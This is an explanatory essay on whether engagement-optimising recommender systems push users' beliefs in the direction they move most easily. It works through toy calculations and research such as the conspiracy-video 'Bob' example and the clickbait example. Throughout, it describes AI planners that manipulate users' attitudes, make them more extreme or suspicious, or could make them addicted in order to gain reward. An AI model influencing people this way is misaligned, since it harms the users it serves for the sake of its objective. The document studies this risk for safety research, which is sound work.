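# Asymmetric belief change and AI influence: do AI systems push people in the direction they move most easily?

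## What it means for a belief to move more easily one way

AI systems can change what people believe, prefer and trust by choosing what those people read or by talking with them. Belief change is asymmetric when people move more easily in one direction than the other, or when a change is easy to make but hard to reverse. This matters for AI safety because a system that maximises some measure of success might push its users in whichever direction is easier or more profitable, even if nobody who built or operates it wanted it to.

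Suppose a news feed has a user who is mildly suspicious of some group, such as supporters of the other political party. One week of hostile posts about the group raises the user's suspicion by ten points on a hundred-point scale, and it takes three weeks of friendly posts to reverse the change. The feed selects posts to get as many clicks as possible. The difference in speed does not by itself determine whether the feed will make the user more suspicious. If suspicious and trusting users click equally often, changing the user's level of suspicion does not increase clicks. If trusting users click more, lowering suspicion may bring more clicks overall, even though it takes longer.

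Real feeds can shift attitudes of this sort. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. The extension pushed down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes for some participants and inserted more of them for others. Participants then rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with control groups, ratings were 2.11 degrees higher among participants who saw fewer of these posts and 2.48 degrees lower among those who saw more.

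These effects look about equal in size and opposite in direction, but the interventions that produced them were not equally large. The extension pushed down about 85 hostile posts a day for the average participant in the reduced-exposure group and inserted only about 11 a day in the increased-exposure group. The data cannot show that inserting a hostile post does far more harm than pushing one down does good. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling, and pushing one post down a long feed is not the reverse of inserting one. The experiment shows that a feed can move this attitude both ways, but it leaves open whether one way is easier.

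### Planners, attitudes and drift

A *planner* is a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal over several steps, including effects that come from changes in people. Its *reward* is the number it maximises, which for a feed is usually some form of *engagement*, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, shares, replies and time spent. Its *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward it counts. A feed with a horizon of one day doesn't account for how today's posts change the person who returns tomorrow. With a horizon of a hundred days, it can choose posts that lower engagement in the first week if they raise it enough in later weeks.

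The *attitude state* is whatever in a person determines how they respond to the system's next action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use "cognitive state" to mean much the same thing, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A feed never observes this state directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The feed has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on a later article about federal politics.

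People also change their minds without a feed's influence. *Natural drift* is how attitudes would develop without the system, or under a stated neutral substitute for it, and it is the baseline for measuring influence. Suppose a user's suspicion stands at 40 and would have fallen to 35 over a month away from the feed. If the user stays on the feed and suspicion remains at 40, the feed has left it five points higher than it would otherwise have been, although surveys before and after would find no change.

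The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares a system with a baseline policy of doing nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a feed that recommends items at random, to approximate having no recommender. A random feed still shows people items, so the two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

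An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy for it makes users' attitudes develop differently from natural drift. If even one optimal policy leaves users as they would otherwise have been, the objective does not require influence, though a system might still exert some.

### Four asymmetries that are easy to confuse

People who say that suspicion "spreads more easily" than trust may mean any of several things.

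They may mean that users pay more *attention* to one kind of message. Someone scrolling through a feed may stop at the hostile post and pass over the friendly one. Psychologists call a general form of this negativity bias, the tendency of negative information to draw more attention or carry more weight than equally strong positive information. But attention only determines whether a message gets through, and a story can hold a large audience's attention without changing anyone's mind.

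*Response size* is how much a message changes a user's belief once they have taken it in. A user shows *asymmetric updating* if they read a hostile post and an equally strong friendly post with the same care, and the hostile one changes their belief more. Testing for this requires matching the strength of the two messages, which is harder than counting clicks.

*Persistence* is how hard a change is to undo. Suspicion might fade within days once the hostile posts stop, or it might remain, a pattern known as *hysteresis*. The size of a response may not predict how long it lasts. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, extra hostile posts raised participants' anger by about five points on a hundred-point scale, as measured by a survey inside the feed during the experiment, and fewer hostile posts lowered it by about the same amount. A survey after the experiment found no significant effect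 on emotions. It did find a lasting change in warmth toward the other party, but participants took it only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how much of that change remained over the following month. If an attitude shifts quickly and then fades, a planner would have to keep working to maintain it, however easy it was to produce.

*Payoff* differs in that the planner earns more reward from people at one end of the scale than at the other. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives two reasons why this might happen. More content may exist for some preferences than for others, and people with strong preferences for a type of content may engage more than people with neutral ones. Similarly, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) notes that extreme opinions may themselves generate higher engagement.

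Attention, response size and persistence depend on people and their surroundings, whatever the system maximises, but payoff depends on the system's objective. If an operator stopped rewarding the system for clicks and instead rewarded it for users' answers to a monthly satisfaction survey, a different direction of belief change could have the higher payoff, or neither could, even if the users had not changed.

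People most easily confuse attention with payoff, because both appear in the data as extra clicks. A hostile post that draws many clicks benefits the feed immediately, whatever the reader believes afterwards. A payoff asymmetry, as the term is used here, means that the same person clicks more on later posts after becoming suspicious. Only this gives a planner a reason to change the person. Piccardi and colleagues found no clear sign of it. Raising or lowering the number of hostile posts did not significantly change how often participants reposted, favourited or visited. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The study lasted a week, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger one might detect small differences.

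The *easier direction* is the one in which the planner can produce a given change of attitude with less time, effort or lost reward. Which direction is easier depends mostly on the size of the response and how long it persists. The payoff determines whether the planner has any reason to move the attitude that way.

### Planners, click-rankers and directed persuaders

Most large feeds are *click-rankers* rather than planners. They predict how a user will react to each available post and put the posts with the highest predictions at the top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, they work this way because companies have no good way to connect a single choice of post to their long-term goals, such as revenue and returning users, but learn within moments whether the user clicked.

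X has published enough of its algorithm to show what such a ranking looks like. According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the feed starts from roughly 1,500 candidate posts and gives each a score

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight that X assigns to it. In the 2023 version a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Leaving other reactions aside, a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply, a 4 percent chance of a repost and a 10 percent chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.36. X has since updated the prediction model and cut the reply weight to 5.0, but the score is still a weighted sum. Nothing in that sum represents what the user will believe next month.

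A click-ranker can still push people. A user clicks on a hostile post, the ranker predicts more clicks on similar posts and shows them, the posts make the user more suspicious, and the next prediction rises again. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) includes a simple simulation of this loop, in which a feed that matches each user's current opinion moves the simulated users toward the extremes. The model assumes that only agreement drives engagement, so it shows that the loop can occur but doesn't estimate how strong it is on a real platform. In a different simulation in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that looked only one step ahead also drew users' preferences toward a single spot, though less strongly than one that planned further ahead.

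Planners for feeds do exist. Engineers usually build them with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns which actions lead to the most total reward over a sequence of steps. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Pinterest, describes one such system and notes that they remained scarce at the scale of the web. In a live test on a video platform, the system raised the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent. However, it counts rewards only until the user leaves, so it would gain nothing from a change of attitude that brought rewards only the following week. The team also trained it in a simulator that takes its predictions of user behaviour from an existing click model, so it could learn to exploit only changes in users that the click model already captures.

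Some recommender systems in use also optimise over longer horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one that optimises the long-run relationship between viewers and the people who make videos. Its developers ran it for 20 percent of users, over 20 million people, on the Kwai live-streaming feed in 2024, and later for 20 percent of users on the short-video feed of the Chinese company Kuaishou. On the short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. These engagement figures don't measure whether anyone's attitudes changed.

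A *directed persuader* is a person or organisation that uses AI to move others toward a chosen end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses malicious actors who use AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions and political actors who may use it to spread extremist views. It separately discusses products that developers have optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, which several studies found can reinforce harmful beliefs. A directed persuader picks the direction in advance, so asymmetric updating affects only how much effort the persuasion takes. Someone determined to reduce suspicion will still try to do so, even though that is the harder direction. With a planner, the direction depends on what the objective rewards and how difficult each route is, and its operators may never have considered which way it would push people.

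### Russell's argument

The worry about planners owes much to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell considered algorithms that maximise the probability that a user clicks. Such an algorithm can show people what they already like, but Russell argued that it does better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that learns to maximise its reward would learn to make users more extreme. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued more generally that a machine might gradually mold a person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already mold people to comply with those in power.

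Russell argued for this conclusion but did not measure the effect. He wrote as if the process were already under way, and counted the resurgence of fascism among its consequences. His conclusion depends on several empirical premises: the system must be able to gain from effects that arrive later, its posts must change attitudes enough to matter, extreme users must be more predictable, and the learning process must find the strategy despite the noise in people's behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans tie the concern specifically to reinforcement learning, which leaves out the click-rankers that run most feeds. In 2022, three years after Russell's book, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

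A planner whose objective does not penalize changing people has an incentive to make them more predictable, even if the gain is tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they like today. Sceptics may well be right that the gain is that small, but a small increase in clicks could still accompany a large change in beliefs.

It is harder to tell Russell's mechanism apart from ordinary ranking. In an online discussion titled *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant proposed testing this by asking whether training would still produce the same algorithm if extreme political content did not make anyone's views more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, a feed full of extreme posts is weak evidence for planning.

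Russell's argument depends only on users at the extremes generating more clicks, so it would hold even if suspicion rose and fell at the same speed. If both extremes are equally predictable, the argument gives no reason for a system to prefer one over the other. Asymmetric updating could provide that reason by making one extreme easier to reach.

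## When a planner prefers the easy direction: a worked calculation

How much asymmetric updating matters to a planner depends on the size of the asymmetry, the payoff at each extreme and how far ahead the planner looks. An example shows how these factors combine, using invented numbers that don't estimate how real people respond.

Let x be a user's attitude toward the other political party, from −1 (complete suspicion) to +1 (complete trust). At each step the feed can show a hostile post, m = −1, or a friendly one, m = +1. The post moves the user part of the way toward its own position:

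new x = x + a(m − x)

The step size a is 0.2 for hostile posts and 0.1 for friendly ones. A user who starts at 0 moves to −0.2 after one hostile post and −0.36 after two. After n hostile posts the attitude is −(1 − 0.8ⁿ), and after n friendly posts it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Reaching −0.8 therefore takes 8 hostile posts, while reaching +0.8 takes 16 friendly ones.

This is a standard kind of rule, except for the second step size. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a user who reads news items with positions of +1 or −1. The user's new opinion is a weighted average of an initial prejudice, the current opinion and the latest item. If the prejudice has zero weight, their rule is the one above with the same step size in both directions.

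The example includes asymmetric updating but not entrenchment. It takes 8 hostile posts to move a user from 0 to −0.8 but only 6 friendly posts to bring them back, because a post in the example moves people more when it is further from their current view. Many real people may instead dismiss posts that are far from what they believe, which would make both extremes harder to leave.

### How long influence takes to pay

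Suppose that each influencing post costs the planner 1 unit of reward, because it takes the place of a post that the user would have been more likely to click on. Once the user is at −0.8 or beyond, or at +0.8 or beyond, every later step earns 0.5 units more than it would from a neutral user. Assume for now that the attitude then stays where it is. Over a horizon of H steps, a push that takes n posts changes total reward by

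−n + 0.5(H − n)

This is positive when H is greater than 3n. Pushing the user toward suspicion is therefore better than leaving the user alone at horizons longer than 24 steps, while pushing toward trust is better only at horizons longer than 48. Between 24 and 48 steps, only the easy push is an improvement. At a horizon of 36, for example, it gains 6 units, while the hard push loses 6.

A smaller reward widens this range. If each later step brought only 0.1 extra, the easy push would be worthwhile only beyond 88 steps and the hard one only beyond 176. If a feed counts rewards only until the user closes the app, as Pinterest's RecoMind does, a single visit might never last long enough for either push to be worthwhile.

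Beyond 48 steps both pushes pay, and the easy one is always ahead by 12 units: 8 from sending fewer posts and 4 from arriving 8 steps sooner. This lead doesn't grow with the horizon, but any difference in payoff between the two ends does. For the hard end to match the easy one, each step there must earn

0.5 + 12/(H − 16)

At a horizon of 100 this is about 0.64, and at 1,000 it is about 0.51. A planner with a very long horizon will therefore choose the harder direction if the payoff there is even slightly higher. If the payoffs are equal, it will choose the easier direction, however long the horizon. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues includes a more general theorem about long horizons.

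### Discounting and maintenance

The easy direction can keep a large advantage indefinitely if the planner discounts later rewards. Suppose the planner has no final step but values each step's reward at a fraction g of the same reward one step earlier. The easy push is then worth making if g is above about 0.951, and the hard push only if g is above about 0.975. With g = 0.98, the hard end must give a reward of about 0.76 per step to match the easy end's 0.5. Running the system for longer doesn't reduce this figure, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

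The advantage can also last if the planner has to keep showing posts to hold an attitude in place. So far the user has stayed at −0.8 or +0.8 without further posts, but most people also hear from friends, newspapers and other feeds. One friendly post moves a user from −0.8 to −0.62, and it takes 3 hostile posts to undo the change. One hostile post moves a user from +0.8 to +0.44, and it takes 10 friendly posts to undo that.

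Now suppose that an opposing post arrives from outside once every 20 steps, and that the planner earns no extra reward in the step when it arrives. At the suspicious end, the planner spends 3 steps on repairs and collects the extra reward for 16, for a gain of 8 − 3 = 5 units per cycle. At the trusting end, it spends 10 steps on repairs and collects for 9, for a loss of 5.5 units. To gain as much per cycle at the trusting end, it would have to earn an extra reward of about 1.67 per step there, more than three times the reward at the suspicious end. A longer horizon can't bring this ratio down to one, because the additional repairs recur in every cycle.

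A suspicious attitude also withstands more opposing posts than an equally strong trusting one. If all the other posts push the user toward the nearer extreme, the average attitude stays at −0.8 with about 18 percent friendly posts, but at +0.8 with only about 5 percent hostile ones. If 10 percent of posts oppose the planner in each case, the average settles near −0.89 at the suspicious end and only +0.64 at the trusting end. Some people also remain attached to their original opinion, which limits how far any feed can move them. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) calculates these limits for a network of users who influence one another.

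In this example, even a balanced feed leaves the average attitude hostile. If half the posts are hostile and half friendly, in random order, the average settles at −1/3 without any planning. Rossi and colleagues note that unbiased recommendations would leave the user in their model with an unbiased opinion, but that result depends on the model's single step size. With the two step sizes used here, two-thirds of the posts have to be friendly to keep the average at 0.

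The planner's measured effect therefore depends on the baseline. A planner that keeps a user at 0 has changed nothing compared with no feed, but it leaves the user a third of a point more trusting than a random half-and-half feed would.

### Planners with a fixed goal

Like a directed persuader, a planner that aims for a particular attitude pushes users toward it no matter which direction is easier. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) describes such a planner, which uses reinforcement learning to guide users' opinions to a prescribed value while limiting its effort. In the invented example, someone who wants users at +0.8 uses 16 posts per neutral user instead of 8.

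The number of posts needed affects whom a campaign targets. Bringing a user to +0.8 takes 9 friendly posts if they start at +0.5, 16 if they start at 0 and 20 if they start at −0.5. With 180 posts, a campaign could bring 20 mildly trusting people to +0.8 but only 9 mildly suspicious ones. It would also look for people whose step size for friendly posts is unusually large.

Asymmetry can also affect the choice of method when changing any one of several attitudes could achieve the goal. A campaign that wants its candidate to win can make voters warmer toward the candidate or colder toward the opponent. If hostility is easier to produce, attacking the opponent may be the better plan, even though the goal is fixed.

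### Persuading people who do not follow Bayes' rule

Economists have studied fixed-goal persuasion in detail. In the usual model, a sender chooses which test to run but can't lie about the result. A receiver sees the result, forms a belief and acts on it. A *Bayesian* receiver changes their belief exactly as much as probability theory requires. More recent work considers non-Bayesian receivers, some of whom are easier to move in one direction than the other.

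*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2020) models a person who enjoys expecting good outcomes but finds it psychologically uncomfortable to depart from the evidence. Such a person is easier than a Bayesian to persuade to take a risk that might turn out very well, and harder to persuade to be cautious. In one numerical example, a health agency promotes a preventive treatment that is 80 percent effective against an infection whose risk is either 10 or 90 percent. The paper's formulas imply that a Bayesian would accept the treatment once the evidence put the chance of the high risk at about 27 percent, while a wishful thinker would need it to be about 69 percent. A financial broker selling a risky product, however, would find a wishful thinker easier to persuade than a Bayesian. Wishful thinking changes how much evidence the agency and the broker need, but not their goals.

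In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) analyse a wider class of receivers, including a type whose belief ends up partway between the Bayesian answer and some favoured belief. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product is good, and puts a weight of 0.2 on the belief that it is certainly bad. Evidence that would move a Bayesian to 70 percent moves this person to 56, and evidence that would move a Bayesian to 30 moves them to 24. Equally strong evidence therefore moves them up 6 points or down 26.

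Whether such a person is easier or harder to persuade than a Bayesian depends on what the sender and receiver each want. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, within a large class of updating rules, no two can be ranked by ease of persuasion for every combination of goals. They also find that a customer who is biased against a product can end up better off on average than an unbiased one, perhaps because the seller has to provide better evidence to make the sale.

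A sender can also push a receiver one way when the receiver updates equally in both directions. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, by the same fraction in both directions. When a message fully reveals the truth, this is the rule x + a(m − x) with one step size, applied to probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the receiver begins at 0.5 and moves halfway each time, and the sender wants the belief to be as high as possible. The sender reveals the truth and stops if the news is bad, leaving the belief at 0.25. If the news is good, the sender repeats it, and the belief rises to 0.75 and then 0.875. Since good and bad news are equally likely, the average belief is 0.5625, although every message was true. With more repetitions of good news, the average approaches 0.625. The push is upward because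 the sender wants a high belief, and repetition helps because the receiver moves only part of the way each time.

Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, works out when a sender can gain or lose by sending a sequence of messages instead of one. Under certain conditions, order and timing make no difference in any situation if and only if the receiver would reach the same belief whether several pieces of evidence arrived together or one at a time. Some receivers fail this test because they give too little weight to what they already believe. They drift toward 50 percent after a message with no information in it, so a sender who needs them to reach 50 percent can gain by sending such a message first.

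These results apply only partly to feeds, because messages in the economic models contain real evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion never lowers the expected welfare of a receiver with a simple linear bias. This guarantee does not extend to feeds, where a hostile post can make someone more suspicious without telling them anything true about the other party.

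Other published models let the direction of a message affect its influence more directly. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) includes a receiver whose updating error depends on the message. In *Dynamics of Public Opinion Evolution with Asymmetric Cognitive Bias* (2021), people may respond more to a unit of negative information than to a unit of positive information. In *Stable target opinion through power law bias in information exchange* (2018), each person keeps separate counts of the positive and negative opinions they have met and gives the negative ones extra weight. As negative opinions accumulate, it becomes harder for positive ones to prevail. The two-step-size rule is a much simpler version of the same idea.

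### Why linear control models miss the effect

Engineers often treat a recommender as a controller that steers a network of opinions. Most of their models are linear, so if a push moves an opinion up by some amount, an equal push in the opposite direction moves it down by the same amount. Engineers commonly measure effort by squaring the size of each push and adding up the squares.

These two assumptions rule out a cheaper side. Take any series of pushes that moves opinions from rest to a target, and reverse every push. Opinions now move to the opposite target, and the effort is unchanged because squaring removes the sign. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, give the minimum effort needed to reach a target x from rest as

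E = xᵀG⁻¹x

where G is a matrix that depends on the network, the points at which the controller can push, and the time available. For a single opinion this is x²/G, so −0.8 and +0.8 both cost 0.64/G.

Yan and colleagues find that some directions take far more effort than others. When a controller can push on only one member of a network, the effort needed for the hardest direction grows exponentially with the size of the network. But a "direction" in their analysis is a pattern of opinions across many people, such as half the network moving up while the other half moves down. Pushing toward the opposite pattern takes the same effort.

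In a linear model, steering opinions one way can take more energy than steering them the other way if something already pulls them to one side. In *How zealots affect the energy cost for controlling complex social networks*, Chen and Yong (2021) add a zealot, a person with a fixed opinion z, to a network that a controller is steering toward an opinion c. The energy required then includes a term proportional to c times z, which changes sign when the target moves to the other side. A zealot who opposes the controller can reduce the energy required in one version of their model, but always increases it in another version, where people conform to their neighbours.

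An analyst who fits a linear model to people with two step sizes could therefore mistake asymmetric updating for an outside pull. Under the half-and-half feed, the average attitude changes at each step by −0.15x − 0.05. A linear model can reproduce this exactly, with the −0.05 as a constant pull toward suspicion. That pull would continue if the feed stopped, whereas attitudes in the invented example would stop moving. Restricting the analysis to small changes, where linear models are usually most accurate, doesn't solve the problem. If weaker posts had proportionally smaller effects, a hostile post would still move a neutral user twice as far as an equally weak friendly one.

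Recent designs for recommenders keep the linear structure. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca assume that each recommendation pulls the user's opinion toward it with equal strength from either side, and they include a squared penalty on effort. The planner is rewarded for engagement when a recommendation agrees with the user, and the reward for agreement is the same at −0.8 as at +0.8. Their shorter paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), shows that rewarding engagement too heavily can make opinions grow without limit. Such a model can show a general risk of extremism, but any preference for one side has to come from the users' starting opinions or their surroundings.

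### Swapping the step sizes

A planner might push users in the easier direction because it is easier or because the payoff is higher there. We can test which explanation is right by swapping the step sizes, so that friendly posts have 0.2 and hostile posts 0.1, and recalculating the best policy with everything else fixed. If the policy reverses, the asymmetry determined the direction.

The table applies this test to the invented example, again assuming that attitudes stay in place once they reach an end.

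| Horizon | Extra reward per step at the suspicious end | Extra reward per step at the trusting end | Best policy | Best policy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Push toward suspicion | Push toward trust |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Push toward suspicion | Push toward trust |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Push toward trust | Push toward trust |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Push toward suspicion | Push toward suspicion |

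With payoffs of 0.5 for suspicion and 0.6 for trust, the planner pushes toward suspicion because the difference is too small to make up for the longer route to trust. Raising the payoff for trust to 0.7 makes it push toward trust instead. In the last row, the planner pushes toward suspicion both before the swap, when suspicion is the easier direction, and after it, when suspicion is the harder one, so the payoff determines its choice.

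An engineer can run this test in a simulator, where the step sizes are settings in the code. Swapping them also changes the natural drift. The half-and-half feed now settles at +1/3, so any measure of influence needs a new baseline. Researchers can't swap the step sizes of real people, so the nearest substitute is to compare a topic on which people move more easily in one direction with one on which they move more easily in the other. This works only if the two topics have similar payoffs.

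## A formal model of changeable preferences: the conspiracy-video example

In the worked calculation, the planner simply got a bonus when the user was at either extreme. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the bonus comes from the user's own ratings, which change as the user changes. In their main example, an AI system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos.

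### Ratings that change with the person

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays the same throughout.

A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, adds a person whose scoring can change. It has five parts:

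M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of outside states, A the set of actions, and Θ the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), the score a person in that state would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

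Each reward function scores every step, including steps when the person will be in a different cognitive state. Bob can have a view today about whether the system should show him conspiracy videos next year, when he may have come to like them. A single step therefore has as many scores as there are cognitive states, and the DR-MDP does not specify which one counts. An engineer could treat the cognitive state as part of the ordinary state and write one reward function, but would still have to decide which of these scores to use in it.

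Feeds built with reinforcement learning count clicks, which reflect the user's preferences at the time, so they score each step by the preferences the user has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores *real-time reward*, one of eight candidate objectives they compare.

The scores are what the best available method of learning preferences would output if engineers applied it to the person in that cognitive state. They would include the person's moods, biases and mistakes, so they don't represent anyone's true interests. Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers will ever have access to truer scores.

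### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced, and he starts in the natural one. At each step the system can show him a conspiracy video, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Nothing else in his world changes. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

| | Show a conspiracy video | Do nothing |
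|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Natural Bob sees the first video, which scores −100. Influenced Bob sees all the later ones, which score +100 each. Showing videos throughout a horizon of H steps therefore earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

while doing nothing earns 10H. At two steps, doing nothing is better, by 20 to 0. At three steps, the videos are better, by 100 to 30, and their lead grows with every further step.

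Neither version of Bob would arrive at that total of 100. Natural Bob would score three steps of videos at −300 and three steps of nothing at +30. Influenced Bob would score the same two sequences at +300 and −300. The videos total 100 only because natural Bob scores the first step and influenced Bob scores the other two.

Bob takes one step to convert and one step to recover, so the two changes are equally fast, but they lose the system different amounts of reward. Showing natural Bob a video immediately loses 110, since the system gets −100 instead of +10, while leaving influenced Bob alone loses 200. A planner that looks two steps ahead would therefore never convert natural Bob, but it would keep showing him videos if a friend had already converted him. From outside, this might look like entrenchment, although Bob would recover after one step without a video.

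The planner converts Bob because influenced Bob scores each video at +100. If he scored each video at +11, conversion would be worthwhile only at horizons of 112 steps or more, and at +10 or less it would never be worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers because they seemed like plausible answers from someone in Bob's position. The example proves that an ordinary-looking objective can favour a change the person opposes beforehand, but it is not evidence of how often real systems face such payoffs.

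### Defining influence

A DR-MDP formalizes natural drift as the *natural reward evolution*, the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, …) when the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and there is an influence incentive if every optimal policy does so. Bob would stay in the natural state if the system did nothing. At horizons of three or more steps, the only optimal policy for real-time reward moves him out of that state, so optimizing real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

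This definition includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour unsettles the people who use it. Every optimal policy then changes those people, so there is an influence incentive, even though the system gains nothing from the change. A narrower definition from earlier research would exclude this case, because it counts an incentive only if direct control over people's cognitive states would let the system score differently. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental changes can also do harm. A system can therefore have an influence incentive in their sense without exploiting changes in its users.

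They also offer a rough definition of an incentive *towards* a particular cognitive state. The state must be the most likely one at a chosen time under every optimal policy, but not if the system does nothing. By this definition, real-time reward creates an incentive towards influenced Bob.

The test can miss a push in the direction a person moves most easily, because they may already be drifting that way. For example, a user might have a 60 percent chance of becoming suspicious without the feed and a 95 percent chance with the optimal feed. The feed has an influence incentive, but by this definition it has no incentive towards suspicion, because suspicion is the most likely outcome either way. Comparing the two probabilities would detect the push.

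### Changes that cannot be undone

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person whose reward function can change once and never change back. The change happens only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. There are finitely many states and actions, and the outcome of each action is deterministic.

Let r₀ be the highest average real-time reward per step that the system can earn in the long run without ever causing the change. Let r₁ be the long-run average that some policy earns after it. The theorem states that if

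r₁ − r₀ > ε

for some positive number ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

In the proof, reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. Afterwards the system gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds this loss. Because the problem is finite and every outcome is certain, each policy eventually settles into a repeating cycle, so the long-run averages exist. The number of policies that avoid the change is also finite, so there is some horizon beyond which none of them is optimal.

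The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with r₁ = 100 and r₀ = 10. It would still apply if natural Bob scored the first video at −1,000,000, but converting him would then become worthwhile at 11,113 steps instead of 3.

A one-way change is the most extreme asymmetry possible, because moving the person back is impossible. Yet the theorem's inequality compares only the payoffs before and after the change. The difficulty of causing the change affects only how long the horizon must be.

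The worked calculation gave the same result for long horizons, except where the planner discounted later rewards or had to keep repairing the attitude. The theorem rules out both exceptions by assuming that every step counts equally and the change never wears off. It also lets the planner push in only one direction, so it can show that a planner would change someone, but not which of two directions the planner would choose. The model with two step sizes can show which direction the planner would choose.

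If the change instead lowers the payoff, a patient planner has a strong reason to avoid causing it, because the loss would continue for as long as the system ran.

### Clickbait and the loss of trust

Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example has this reversed reward structure. A feed can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait yields more reward immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and a disillusioned user brings in less reward.

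An invented example shows how the planning horizon matters. Suppose a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but after one piece of clickbait is permanently disillusioned and scores everything at 1. A feed optimized only for the next score shows clickbait immediately. Its total score after ten steps is 17, compared with 50 for a feed that shows only news.

A feed that plans two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait is worth 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait is worth 8 + 1 = 9. If it makes a new two-step plan after each step, the same comparison leads it to show news every time, so it never reaches the planned clickbait. But if the plan accounts for the user leaving for good after a known last step, the feed shows clickbait at that step. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their own version.

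In this example, trust is easy to destroy and impossible to rebuild, so the user moves most easily towards distrust. A short-sighted feed pushes the user that way, while one that plans further ahead protects the user's trust because the loss would be permanent. Asymmetry can therefore make a planner more careful, but only if the damage eventually reduces its reward, as it does here when disillusioned users click less.

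A feed always has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction. They chose ordinary news because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why no horizon is safe in general

Researchers had disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons reduce the incentive to influence people. Bob's example supports shorter ones, and the clickbait example supports longer ones. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn, though, that a system with a longer horizon may also learn to influence people in ways that take longer to increase its reward. In a hypothetical case, an operator lengthens the horizon to remove clickbait, and the system then learns to get more reward by making users addicted.

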